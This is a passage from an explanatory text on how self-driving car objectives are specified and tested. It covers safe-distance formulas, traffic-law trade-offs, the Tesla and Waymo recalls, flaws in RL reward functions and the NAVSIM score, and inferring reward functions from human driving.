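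Uncertainty is a problem for rankings, as it is for constraints. If the top rule scores the risk of collision, the car must choose the trajectory with the lowest risk, even if that risk is only one in a billion lower than the next. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes.

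### The safe following distance

"Keep a safe distance" is a rule that a car can follow only after someone defines "safe" in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did this for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It starts from five principles:

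1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give way even where you have the right of way, if others do not respect it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first principle, they imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes less hard than the car in front. The safe distance is the gap that just prevents a collision:

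d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2·b) − u² / (2·B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. t is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking the car behind guarantees, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car behind and 8 m/s² for the car in front:

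| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v·t | Travel during the response time at the starting speed | 10.0 m |
| ½·a·t² | Extra travel from accelerating during that time | 0.4 m |
| (v + a·t)² / (2·b) | Braking distance of the car behind, from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| − u² / (2·B) | Braking distance of the car in front, which adds room | − 25.0 m |
| d | Safe distance | about 43 m |

If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the safe distance to about 24 metres. If each car takes up five metres, a lane at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps and about 2,500 with 24-metre gaps. But the shorter gap is riskier if the braking assumption is wrong. If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², it hits the stopped car in front at about 45 km/h.

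The assumption about the car in front involves the same trade-off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a very high value of B covers more real cases but makes the driving extremely defensive. With no upper limit on B, the last term disappears, the car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example grows to 68 metres. So although the model works as a constraint, its numbers balance caution against traffic flow, much as a weight does.

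When the gap becomes too short, the model requires the car behind to brake by at least b after the response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. A collision could happen only after the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment the car behind still has just enough room to respond and stop, so it either restores the gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that no collisions occur in travel along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems. These proofs depend on the assumed values and cannot show that real cars keep to them.

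Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes an Arizona project to find representative values from recordings of U.S. driving. That would base the model on real traffic, but it could also make habits such as tailgating part of a safety rule.

The model is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, which differs from minimising harm. Censi and colleagues showed the difference by feeding their planner false data that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. When collisions that were the car's own fault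 ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. The second ranking protects the driver in the opposite lane, who has done nothing wrong, and it also protects the manufacturer from liability. A rulebook does not show which of these reasons its designers had.

### Traffic law as a cost or a constraint

Traffic rules often give way to other aims. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. They also describe a Tesla that made the ride more comfortable by entering the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Most people would accept a brief lane violation to save the rider. Crossing into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle is harder to defend, but a planner that penalizes crossing the lane boundary can allow both.

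One argument for letting autonomous vehicles weigh traffic law against other goals is that human drivers already do. They roll through quiet stop signs, go slightly over the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car, weighing the time saved against the danger and the chance of a fine. Other drivers expect this and may be annoyed by a car that keeps exactly to the limit in the fast lane. Google's early self-driving cars had difficulty at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, and many never did. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer. Autonomous vehicles that follow every rule to the letter may slow the traffic around them and lose public support.

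The case for treating traffic law as a constraint is that a machine breaks the law systematically. A driver who rolls through a stop sign decides for one junction, while a company that programs a rolling stop decides in advance for every car and every junction that meets its conditions, so even a small risk adds up. If 50,000 cars each made five rolling stops a day, and each stop added a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash, the fleet would have an extra crash about every 40 days. Human drivers make far more rolling stops in total, but no single company has approved them or can end them with a software update.

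A full stop also protects against mistakes by giving the driver or the sensors more time to detect a cyclist behind a parked van. A car that skips the stop whenever it detects nobody loses that protection when its sensors have missed someone.

Ranking the rules is an option between the two. Designers can put traffic law below safety and above progress and comfort. The car may then cross a line to avoid the scooter rider, but not to avoid the puddle. Applied strictly, this ranking also keeps the car behind a broken-down van forever, as a hard constraint does. Censi and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate rule for blockage and ranking that rule above lane keeping. Chang and colleagues let an ambulance on duty put progress above the rules of the road. Each exception needs conditions that a computer can check, and the car's behaviour depends on how well it checks them.

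Traffic law also has to be translated into a form a car can follow. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes how researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. It presents rulebooks as a way to choose the least bad option when those conditions conflict.

Even a car with a correct ranking can break the law if it doesn't plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road, with a no-overtaking sign ahead, beyond the planning horizon. Every plan complies with the law until the car is too close to the sign to get back into the right lane, and then a violation is unavoidable. The paper's system takes account of the sign as soon as it is within sensor range,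 so the car returns to the right lane in time.

### Tesla's rolling stop

The clearest case of a company treating a traffic law as negotiable involved a driver-assistance system that needed a supervising human. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions under which a car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, without stopping:

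- The driver had enabled the function in the driving profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The exception was deliberate and fairly cautious, since a car travelling at 5.6 mph that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about two metres. Many human drivers are less careful at stop signs. But two of the conditions depended on the car detecting nobody, so if it missed a pedestrian, it would have applied the exception when it should have stopped.

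Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, and on 20 January decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. The recall report called the rolling-stop function a defect because entering the junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision". Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, and the report does not estimate the added risk, so the recall did not settle whether a careful rolling stop is more dangerous than a full one. It did show that Tesla would not keep a written exception to a stop sign, even one that drivers had chosen for themselves. Because the exception was explicit, engineers could find it and switch it off. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, confirms that a software update disabled the function.

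### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall came from a conflict between two aims that both seem reasonable. U.S. drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains how the second aim overrode the first in 3,067 of Waymo's driving systems.

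A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus. The software would then classify the car as possibly impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature for keeping out of the way already existed, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions caused the software to wrongly classify the car as being in the way.

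A different prediction can therefore change which aim the car follows, even if nobody edits the aims. If the school bus rule had ranked strictly above the aim of not impeding others, a wrong prediction about impeding the bus could not have made the car move. Since Waymo's software fix, avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The filing does not say whether Waymo wrote this priority as an explicit rule or trained it into a model.

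The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed the fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall. It reported no collisions and 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, before the rollout finished.

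The filing thus lists no citations after the rollout ended, but this is weak evidence that the fix worked. Waymo submitted the filing on 10 December, only 23 days later, and counted only citations it had linked to this particular behaviour. A car can also pass a stopped school bus for other reasons, or without being cited.

A more recent complaint, a petition to NHTSA, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2026), it received the petition, with links to three videos, on 23 September 2026 and opened a review in October to decide whether to grant it. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the record lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is correct, the cause could be a missed sign, an out-of-date map, or an objective that gives the school limit too little priority. The speeding would look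 the same on video in each case, so investigators would need the vehicle's internal data to identify the cause.

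## Testing whether an objective matches human judgement

A video of a speeding robotaxi cannot show whether its objective was at fault, but some faults in an objective come to light before any car drives. Anyone who has the formula can score two imagined drives with it and see whether the better drive gets the higher score. In 2021, Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, several of them based on this idea, and applied them to the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied 10 of the publications in detail and wrote to the authors to fill gaps. The checks ask:

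1. Does the function reward ways of driving instead of results?
2. Does it rank two drives differently from the way people would?
3. Does it make driving worthwhile at a crash risk that people would reject?
4. Can a car earn reward through behaviour that nobody wanted?
5. Does it leave out something that matters?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did the designers adjust it by trial and error until the car drove well?
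8. Does the publication leave out parts of the problem, such as when a drive ends?

The function has a flaw if the answer to any of the first four questions is "yes", and it may have one if the answer to any of the last four is "yes".

### Rewarding habits instead of results

Arriving on time and hitting nobody are results, while keeping to the middle of the lane is a habit that usually helps produce them. Engineers are tempted to reward habits because results come late. A car that learns by trial and error may drive for minutes before it arrives or crashes, and the final reward does not show which of thousands of steering commands made the difference. Rewarding good habits, which researchers call reward shaping, gives the car feedback at every step.

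Knox and colleagues found clear reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications and arguable cases in another two. Some reward functions gave the car points for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others deducted points for changing lanes, steering anything but straight ahead, or having the turn signal on. These incentives are wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing game, researchers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the track and reported that this was partly why the cars failed to find the best line.

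A penalty on fuel use could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but people do want to save fuel. If the weights are right, a drive that trades some of one real benefit for more of another can be better overall. Few people care about lane-centring for its own sake, so a car that gives up a real benefit to stay closer to the centre of its lane makes the drive worse. Knox and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

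Shaping can also create loopholes. Suppose a car earns a point for every metre it moves closer to its destination and loses nothing for moving away. It can earn points forever by driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Designers give every position a score, such as minus the distance left to travel, and add the change in that score to the car's reward at each step. On a circular route, the car loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back. If all the end states also share one score, these additions sum to the same total for every drive from a given start, so they cannot change which drive is best.

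This method requires designers to keep the shaping separate from the true reward. None of the eight shaped functions that Knox and colleagues studied in detail kept the two separate, and only two of the eight publications acknowledged the shaping.

Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes by taking a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the function probably has a loophole. They found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving publications, perhaps because the designers had watched their cars and fixed the obvious loopholes.

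### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check needs only two drives that nearly everyone ranks the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten functions they studied in detail. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

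The table gives four of their estimates, with the score for a completed trip alongside.

| Driving task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turn at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the junction function scores the parked car higher than the crashed one. In the roundabout function, a car moving at 5 m/s earns 5 points every tenth of a second and a collision deducts 10 points, so a crash cancels the reward for about 0.2 seconds of driving. The town function ranks the two cars wrongly mainly because the parked car loses points for every second it spends below the target speed, until a six-minute limit runs out, while a collision deducts only 50 points.

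These scores depend on speeds and trip lengths that Knox and colleagues assumed where the publications gave none. They expect other reasonable assumptions to leave the rankings unchanged, and the gaps are wide enough to make that plausible. One of the seven functions came from the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

### Calculating the acceptable crash rate

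Putting a crash below parking is a very low standard. The third check measures how far below it is. It compares staying parked, which is certain, with a gamble in which the car arrives with probability p and crashes halfway with probability 1 − p. At the indifference point, the two options score the same on average:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

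km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip that ends in the crash.

An objective for a 10 km trip might give +100 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing halfway. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p, the probability of arriving, is 0.5. At that probability, the car completes an average of one trip for each crash, so it drives 10 + 5 = 15 km per crash. With this objective, a car that crashes once every 16 km scores better on average than one that stays parked.

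Suppose a regulator will accept only one crash per 800,000 km. That is 80,000 trip lengths, made up of 79,999.5 completed trips and one half trip. For driving to score the same as parking, the crash penalty must equal the total reward from the completed trips, which is 79,999.5 × 100, or about 8 million. If a designer raises the penalty from 100 to only 10,000, driving still scores better than parking whenever crashes are rarer than one per 1,005 km, even though the designer may feel that safety now dominates.

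The score for parking also affects the acceptable distance between crashes. If the designer subtracts 20 points when the car stays parked, to reflect a stranded passenger, that distance falls from 800,000 km to about 667,000 km, even with the 8 million penalty.

Knox and colleagues ran this test on the two functions that had passed the previous one. The junction function breaks even at 0.11 km per crash, or one crash every six turns. The other, which rewards driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of 16–17-year-old US drivers who are over the legal alcohol limit by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even under the stricter function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still break even.

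The comparison is rough because the human figures count only crashes that police recorded, and the two functions cover short stretches of difficult driving, where crashes per kilometre would be higher than on an average road. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a factor of 2,000.

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that large penalties can teach a car not to move. A car midway through training might crash on one trip in 100. With a penalty of 8 million points per crash, driving would then average about −80,000 points per trip, compared with 0 for staying parked. The learning algorithm would settle on staying parked, and the car would get no more practice. At this crash rate, driving scores higher than staying parked only if the penalty is below 9,900.

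Knox and colleagues reply that parking is the right choice for a car that drives so badly, and that the problem is how the car learns. Engineers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is temporary shaping to help the car learn, and the objective for the finished car, which represents what people want, never changes. But Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and listed a demonstration as future work.

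### Omissions, double counting and tuning

An objective that ignores comfort can produce a harsh ride, as in the earlier example of the racing car. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found nine publications that left comfort out. Many of the collision penalties they reviewed were fixed, so a light bump was penalised as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The crowd-driving function that Knox and colleagues tested avoids this by making the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed.

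Double counting is harder to notice. An objective might include one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car in a crash, but removing either would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair penalty already covers it.

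Even a term that seems obvious can measure the wrong thing. Suppose an objective scores progress as the share of the route that the car completes. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would average 50%, and so would one that cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. A commuter would probably much prefer the second. The value of a partly completed trip depends on where the passenger ends up and why they were travelling, which the car seldom knows.

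All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error. A reward function adjusted this way may suit only the roads and learning algorithm that the team used, and it gives that algorithm an unfair advantage when the team later compares it with others. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and for correcting the objective when the car's behaviour has changed the designers' minds about what they want.

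They also propose setting weights without tuning by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a completed trip in the earlier example is worth $20, each point is worth 20 cents and the 8 million point penalty is $1.6 million per crash. Nobody can say whether 8 million points is too many, but an economist could compare $1.6 million with estimates of what crashes cost.

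Only one of the ten publications studied in detail fully described its reward function, how it discounted later rewards, the length of each time step and the conditions that end a drive. These details can change the objective. In the junction task, a parked car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds until time runs out. With the 20-second limit, driving scores higher than parking if the car crashes on fewer than one turn in six. If the limit is raised to 60 seconds and nothing else changes, driving scores higher even if the car crashes on one turn in three.

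### Taking the NAVSIM score apart

The functions that Knox and colleagues reviewed are now several years old, and many researchers have since turned to ready-made benchmark scores. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly take a network trained to imitate human drivers and train it further with a NAVSIM score as the reward. *iPad* (2025) instead calculates the score's components for the trajectories that the network proposes during training, and *DriveFuture* (2026) describes using the score to pick the best of a set of candidates.

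The original version, the PDM Score or PDMS, is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the formula to choose among its own proposals. As in the formula given earlier, it multiplies a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort by penalty factors for collisions and leaving the road. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, adopted an extended version, the EPDMS:

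Score = collision × road area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

The table explains each component, using thresholds that *iPad* and *CodeWAM* (2026) list.

| Component | Effect | How a trajectory loses points |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Multiplies by 0, ½ or 1 | Hits a road user and is at fault (0), or hits a static object (½) |
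| Road area | Multiplies by 0 or 1 | Any corner of the car leaves the drivable area |
| Direction | Multiplies by 0, ½ or 1 | Covers at least 2 m (½) or 6 m (0) in an oncoming lane within one second |
| Traffic lights | Multiplies by 0 or 1 | Runs a red light |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | Would hit something within a second at its current speed and heading |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Covers less distance than the rule-based planner judges safely possible |
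| Lane keeping | Weight 2 | Strays over 0.5 m from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds, outside junctions |
| History comfort | Weight 2 | Moves harshly, including where the plan joins the car's past motion |
| Extended comfort | Weight 2 | Differs too sharply from the plan made a moment earlier |

This score does better than most of the 2021 functions on the crash-or-park test. A car that stays still on an open road gets no points for progress but can keep all its other points, scoring 11/16, or 0.69. A car that is at fault in a crash with another road user scores 0.

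The indifference test gives a worse result. A car that drives perfectly except for causing a crash in some scenes still outscores a stationary car, which gets 0.69, as long as it crashes in fewer than 5 of every 16 scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so at 40 km/h this is about one crash every 120 metres. Under the original score, a stationary car gets 7/12, and the moving car beats it with up to 5 crashes in 12 scenes. The benchmark's designers built the score to compare planners, and nobody proposes it as a safety standard. But a reward determines how much risk is worth taking, whether or not anyone intended it to. An otherwise perfect trajectory that makes 60% of the possible progress scores 0.875. A bolder one that makes full progress averages more than that unless its chance of causing a crash exceeds one in eight, although near misses would also lose it time-to-collision points.

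The score does not depend on impact speed or the type of road user, so hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h scores the same as nudging a lorry's bumper. In 2025, the extended score added lane keeping, a habit of the kind that Knox and colleagues criticised.

The score also penalises some lane departures twice. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car overtakes through the empty oncoming lane at 18 km/h. It covers 5 metres there in a second, which halves its score. If it stays off-centre for more than two seconds, it also loses the lane-keeping points. Its score is then ½ × 14/16, or 0.44, whereas stopping behind the van scores at least 0.69. At 25 km/h the overtaking car scores 0, as it would for hitting someone.

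To deal with such cases, Cao and colleagues added the filter mentioned earlier, which cancels a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule. *CodeWAM* specifies that the filter applies when the human's score for that component is zero, and only in the original recorded scenes, not the synthetic ones that the benchmark generates from them. The filter cancels the penalty for a sensible overtaking manoeuvre if the human also made one. It can also cancel the penalty for bad driving, because the lane-keeping component is pass or fail. If the human strayed 0.6 metres from the lane centre, a planner that strays twice as far loses no lane-keeping points.

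### Comparing the score with people's choices

Cao and colleagues tested their method on 83 planners and found that its scores correlated well with the results of longer, interactive simulations (R² = 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). But the simulator's own score is handwritten, and the *NAVSIM* paper describes the original PDMS as a reimplementation of that score. The correlation therefore shows that a short test can predict the result of a longer one, but gives little evidence about whether people would agree with either. The test also left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort components, which the simulator did not support.

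*NAVSIM* had earlier removed every scene in which the human driver's trajectory scored below 0.8. This got rid of faulty labels, such as badly placed outlines around vehicles, and ensured that each remaining scene had an acceptable solution. The filter may also have removed scenes in which a good driver had reason to do something the score penalises.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, compared the extended score directly with human choices. They first scored the human drivers in the NAVSIM recordings, who averaged 0.90 to 0.92. The drivers scored nearly full marks for safety, but only 0.87 to 0.90 for lane keeping and about the same for progress. Among the low scores, they found drivers who had moved over slightly to leave room or slowed down for good reason. In one scene, a trajectory that briefly moved left to keep a safe gap scored lower than one that stayed in its lane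 but made unnecessarily little progress. The lane-keeping penalty is 2/16 of the score, the same as losing 40% of the possible progress.

They then built a test of 1,166 pairs, each containing the human's trajectory and an alternative. In 663 pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other made more progress. In the other 503, the human was slower and both trajectories had full marks on everything except progress. An annotator chose the better trajectory in each pair. The extended score matched that choice 41.4% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

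Song and colleagues selected pairs in which they expected the score to fail, so that figure does not mean the score is wrong about most driving. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the score always favours the faster trajectory. The annotator chose the slower human trajectory in 304 of them, so the score could match the annotator's choice in only the other 199. The formula they give also leaves out the human filter, which would have restored the lane-keeping points in some of the remaining pairs. The annotator was the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and nobody checked whether other people would make the same choices.

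Song and colleagues also trained a model to judge the pairs from camera images, a map and two of the component scores. It matched the annotator 76.0% of the time, far more often than the formula did, while GPT-5 without special training matched 55.2%. Always choosing the human's trajectory would have matched 912 of the 1,166 choices, or 78%. The model's input doesn't label the human's trajectory, so the model cannot simply apply that rule, but it may have learned to recognise human driving more than to judge what a scene requires. This is a particular concern because its training data marked the human as correct in every pair that set lane keeping against progress. The model also changed its answer in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

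Few other studies compare driving scores with human choices. The rulebook that Chang and colleagues tested in 2026 matched 80.9% of a crowd's verdicts. That test used different scenes and did not include pairs chosen to expose the rulebook's weaknesses, so the two results are not comparable. A Waymo challenge in 2025 used a score based on human ratings. Experts supplied three trajectories with a rating for each, and a planner's score depended on the trajectory closest to its own. Song and colleagues object that without a public marking guide, nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

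### Training on the score

Once researchers train a planner on a score, a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving. Yang and colleagues collected published results for planners that were trained further after imitation learning. For three of these planners, the results include both the original NAVSIM score, here out of 100, and the share of routes completed successfully in Bench2Drive, a simulation in which other traffic reacts to the car.

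| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 58% |

EvaDrive scored almost the same on NAVSIM as the 95 that *NAVSIM* reports for human drivers, yet it failed on most Bench2Drive routes. AutoVLA has the lowest NAVSIM score of the three and the highest success rate. Three planners with different designs are too few to establish a pattern, and Bench2Drive uses simulated images while NAVSIM uses real ones. But the results show that a planner can get a near-human score on four-second scenes and still drive poorly over a whole route.

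Planners' NAVSIM scores have also bunched together. Two other planners, EponaV2 and SpanVLA, score 90.4 and 90.3 on the original benchmark, but 52.0 and 40.1 on a harder set of scenes scored with the extended version. Yang and colleagues warn that small differences in the headline score are now hard to interpret. Bunching also affects training, because many current methods have the planner propose several trajectories for a scene and learn from the differences between their scores. When all the proposals score about the same, the planner learns almost nothing.

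Several of the faults from 2021 remain. Yang and colleagues report that researchers who combine several rewards usually still tune the weights by hand, and do not always publish the rules by which one component can cancel the rest. A planner can raise its total by improving an easy component without driving better overall, and a gain in progress can offset a loss of safety so that the total does not show it. Yang and colleagues recommend analysing each component separately. The NAVSIM formulas and code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations above, though *DriveFuture* notes that some published EPDMS results come from an earlier version of the code, before a correction to the human filter.

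*NAVSIM* defends its weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places if all the weights had been equal. This supports using the weights to rank finished planners but does not show that they are suitable as a reward, because training with different weights can change how a planner learns to drive.

Software can also learn a reward function from human driving or from people's choices between trajectories. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to check the result, since the true objective is unknown. They suggest running their checks on learned functions too, as a partial test. For example, a function that scores a crash above leaving the car parked is wrong, even if it was learned from a lot of human data.

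## Inferring objectives from how people drive

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which cost, if any, makes a given control law optimal. A control law is a formula that turns a system's state into a command. Engineers usually choose the cost first and compute the law from it. By reversing that order, Kalman founded the field of inverse optimal control. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts that he showed that some laws keep a linear system stable without being optimal for any meaningful cost, and worked out which laws are optimal.

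Lane keeping is a simple case. Suppose a controller sets the car's sideways acceleration by this law:

acceleration = −k₁ × offset from lane centre − k₂ × sideways speed

Take costs that add up the squares of the offset, the sideways speed and the acceleration over time, with a weight of 1 on acceleration. The law minimises such a cost only if the other two weights are:

weight on offset = k₁²

weight on sideways speed = k₂² − 2k₁

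With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the weights are 1 and 2. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.6, a car that starts a metre from the centre of the lane swings about 37 cm past it before settling there. The weight on sideways speed is then −1.64, which would reward sideways movement, so no sensible cost of this form explains how this car drives.

When a control law has a cost function that explains it, that cost function is not unique. For example, weights of 10, 20 and 10 give the same law as weights of 1, 2 and 1. Human driving is harder to analyse than a linear law, but it raises the same two difficulties. Some of it fits none of the objectives under consideration, and the rest fits many.

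### Five driving styles

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all driving is equally good. To choose one function from the set, they looked for the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but this may not be the driver's real objective.

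Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to driving. They wrote that although they could drive competently, they could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. If a controller produces the same average features as the driver, it must also earn the same average reward, whatever the driver's true weights are. Their algorithm uses this fact:

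1. Average the features over the recorded driving.
2. Start with any controller and average its features too.
3. Find the weights under which the driver beats every controller found so far by the widest margin.
4. Compute the best controller for those weights and add it to the set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negligible.

The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulator, on a three-lane highway where the car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other traffic. The car could change lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, inspected the resulting controllers and picked one.

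| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, driver / controller | Time in right lane, driver / controller | Learned weight on collision | Learned weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 | 0.032 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | 0.234 | 0.058 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 | 0.093 |
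| Drive off-road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | 0.108 | 0.059 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 0.009 | −0.510 |

The controllers reproduced all five driving styles, the dangerous ones as readily as the careful ones, and the method has no test for whether a driver is worth learning from.

The learned weights are less reliable than the behaviour. The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, yet the learned weight on collisions is slightly positive because that driver often hit them. For the careful driver, the collision penalty is only about three times the reward for being in the right lane instead of the middle one. Leaving the other features aside, a tenth of a second in collision is penalized as much as a third of a second in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and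 that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers performance only in the environment where the driver gave the demonstration, so it does not apply when the weights are used on a different road.

### What two choices reveal

A smaller example shows how much a single choice can say about the weights. Suppose a driver approaching a junction cares about lost time and hard braking:

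cost = a × seconds lost + b × (peak braking)²

A driver can either lose 4 seconds and brake at no more than 1 m/s², or lose 1 second and brake at 3 m/s². If the penalty is a for each second lost plus b times the square of the hardest braking, the first option has a penalty of 4a + b and the second a + 9b. If the driver prefers the first, its penalty should be lower, so 8b is greater than 3a and b/a is above 0.375.

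At another junction, the same driver prefers losing 2 seconds with braking of 1.5 m/s² to losing 6 seconds with braking of 0.5 m/s². This means 2a + 2.25b is less than 6a + 0.25b, so b/a is below 2. If the driver also prefers losing 2 seconds with braking of 2 m/s² to losing 4 seconds with braking of 1 m/s², the upper limit on b/a falls to 0.67.

Further choices narrow the estimate of the ratio only if the options are almost equally good to the driver. A thousand choices of a gentle stop over an equally quick harsh one would show only that b is positive. No number of choices can determine the scale of the weights, because a = 1 and b = 0.5 give the same ranking of every pair of options as a = 100 and b = 50.

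The calculation also assumes a perfectly consistent driver. If the driver once chooses the harsh stop in the first pair, perhaps through inattention, b/a would have to be both above and below 0.375, so no weights fit.

### The maximum-entropy model

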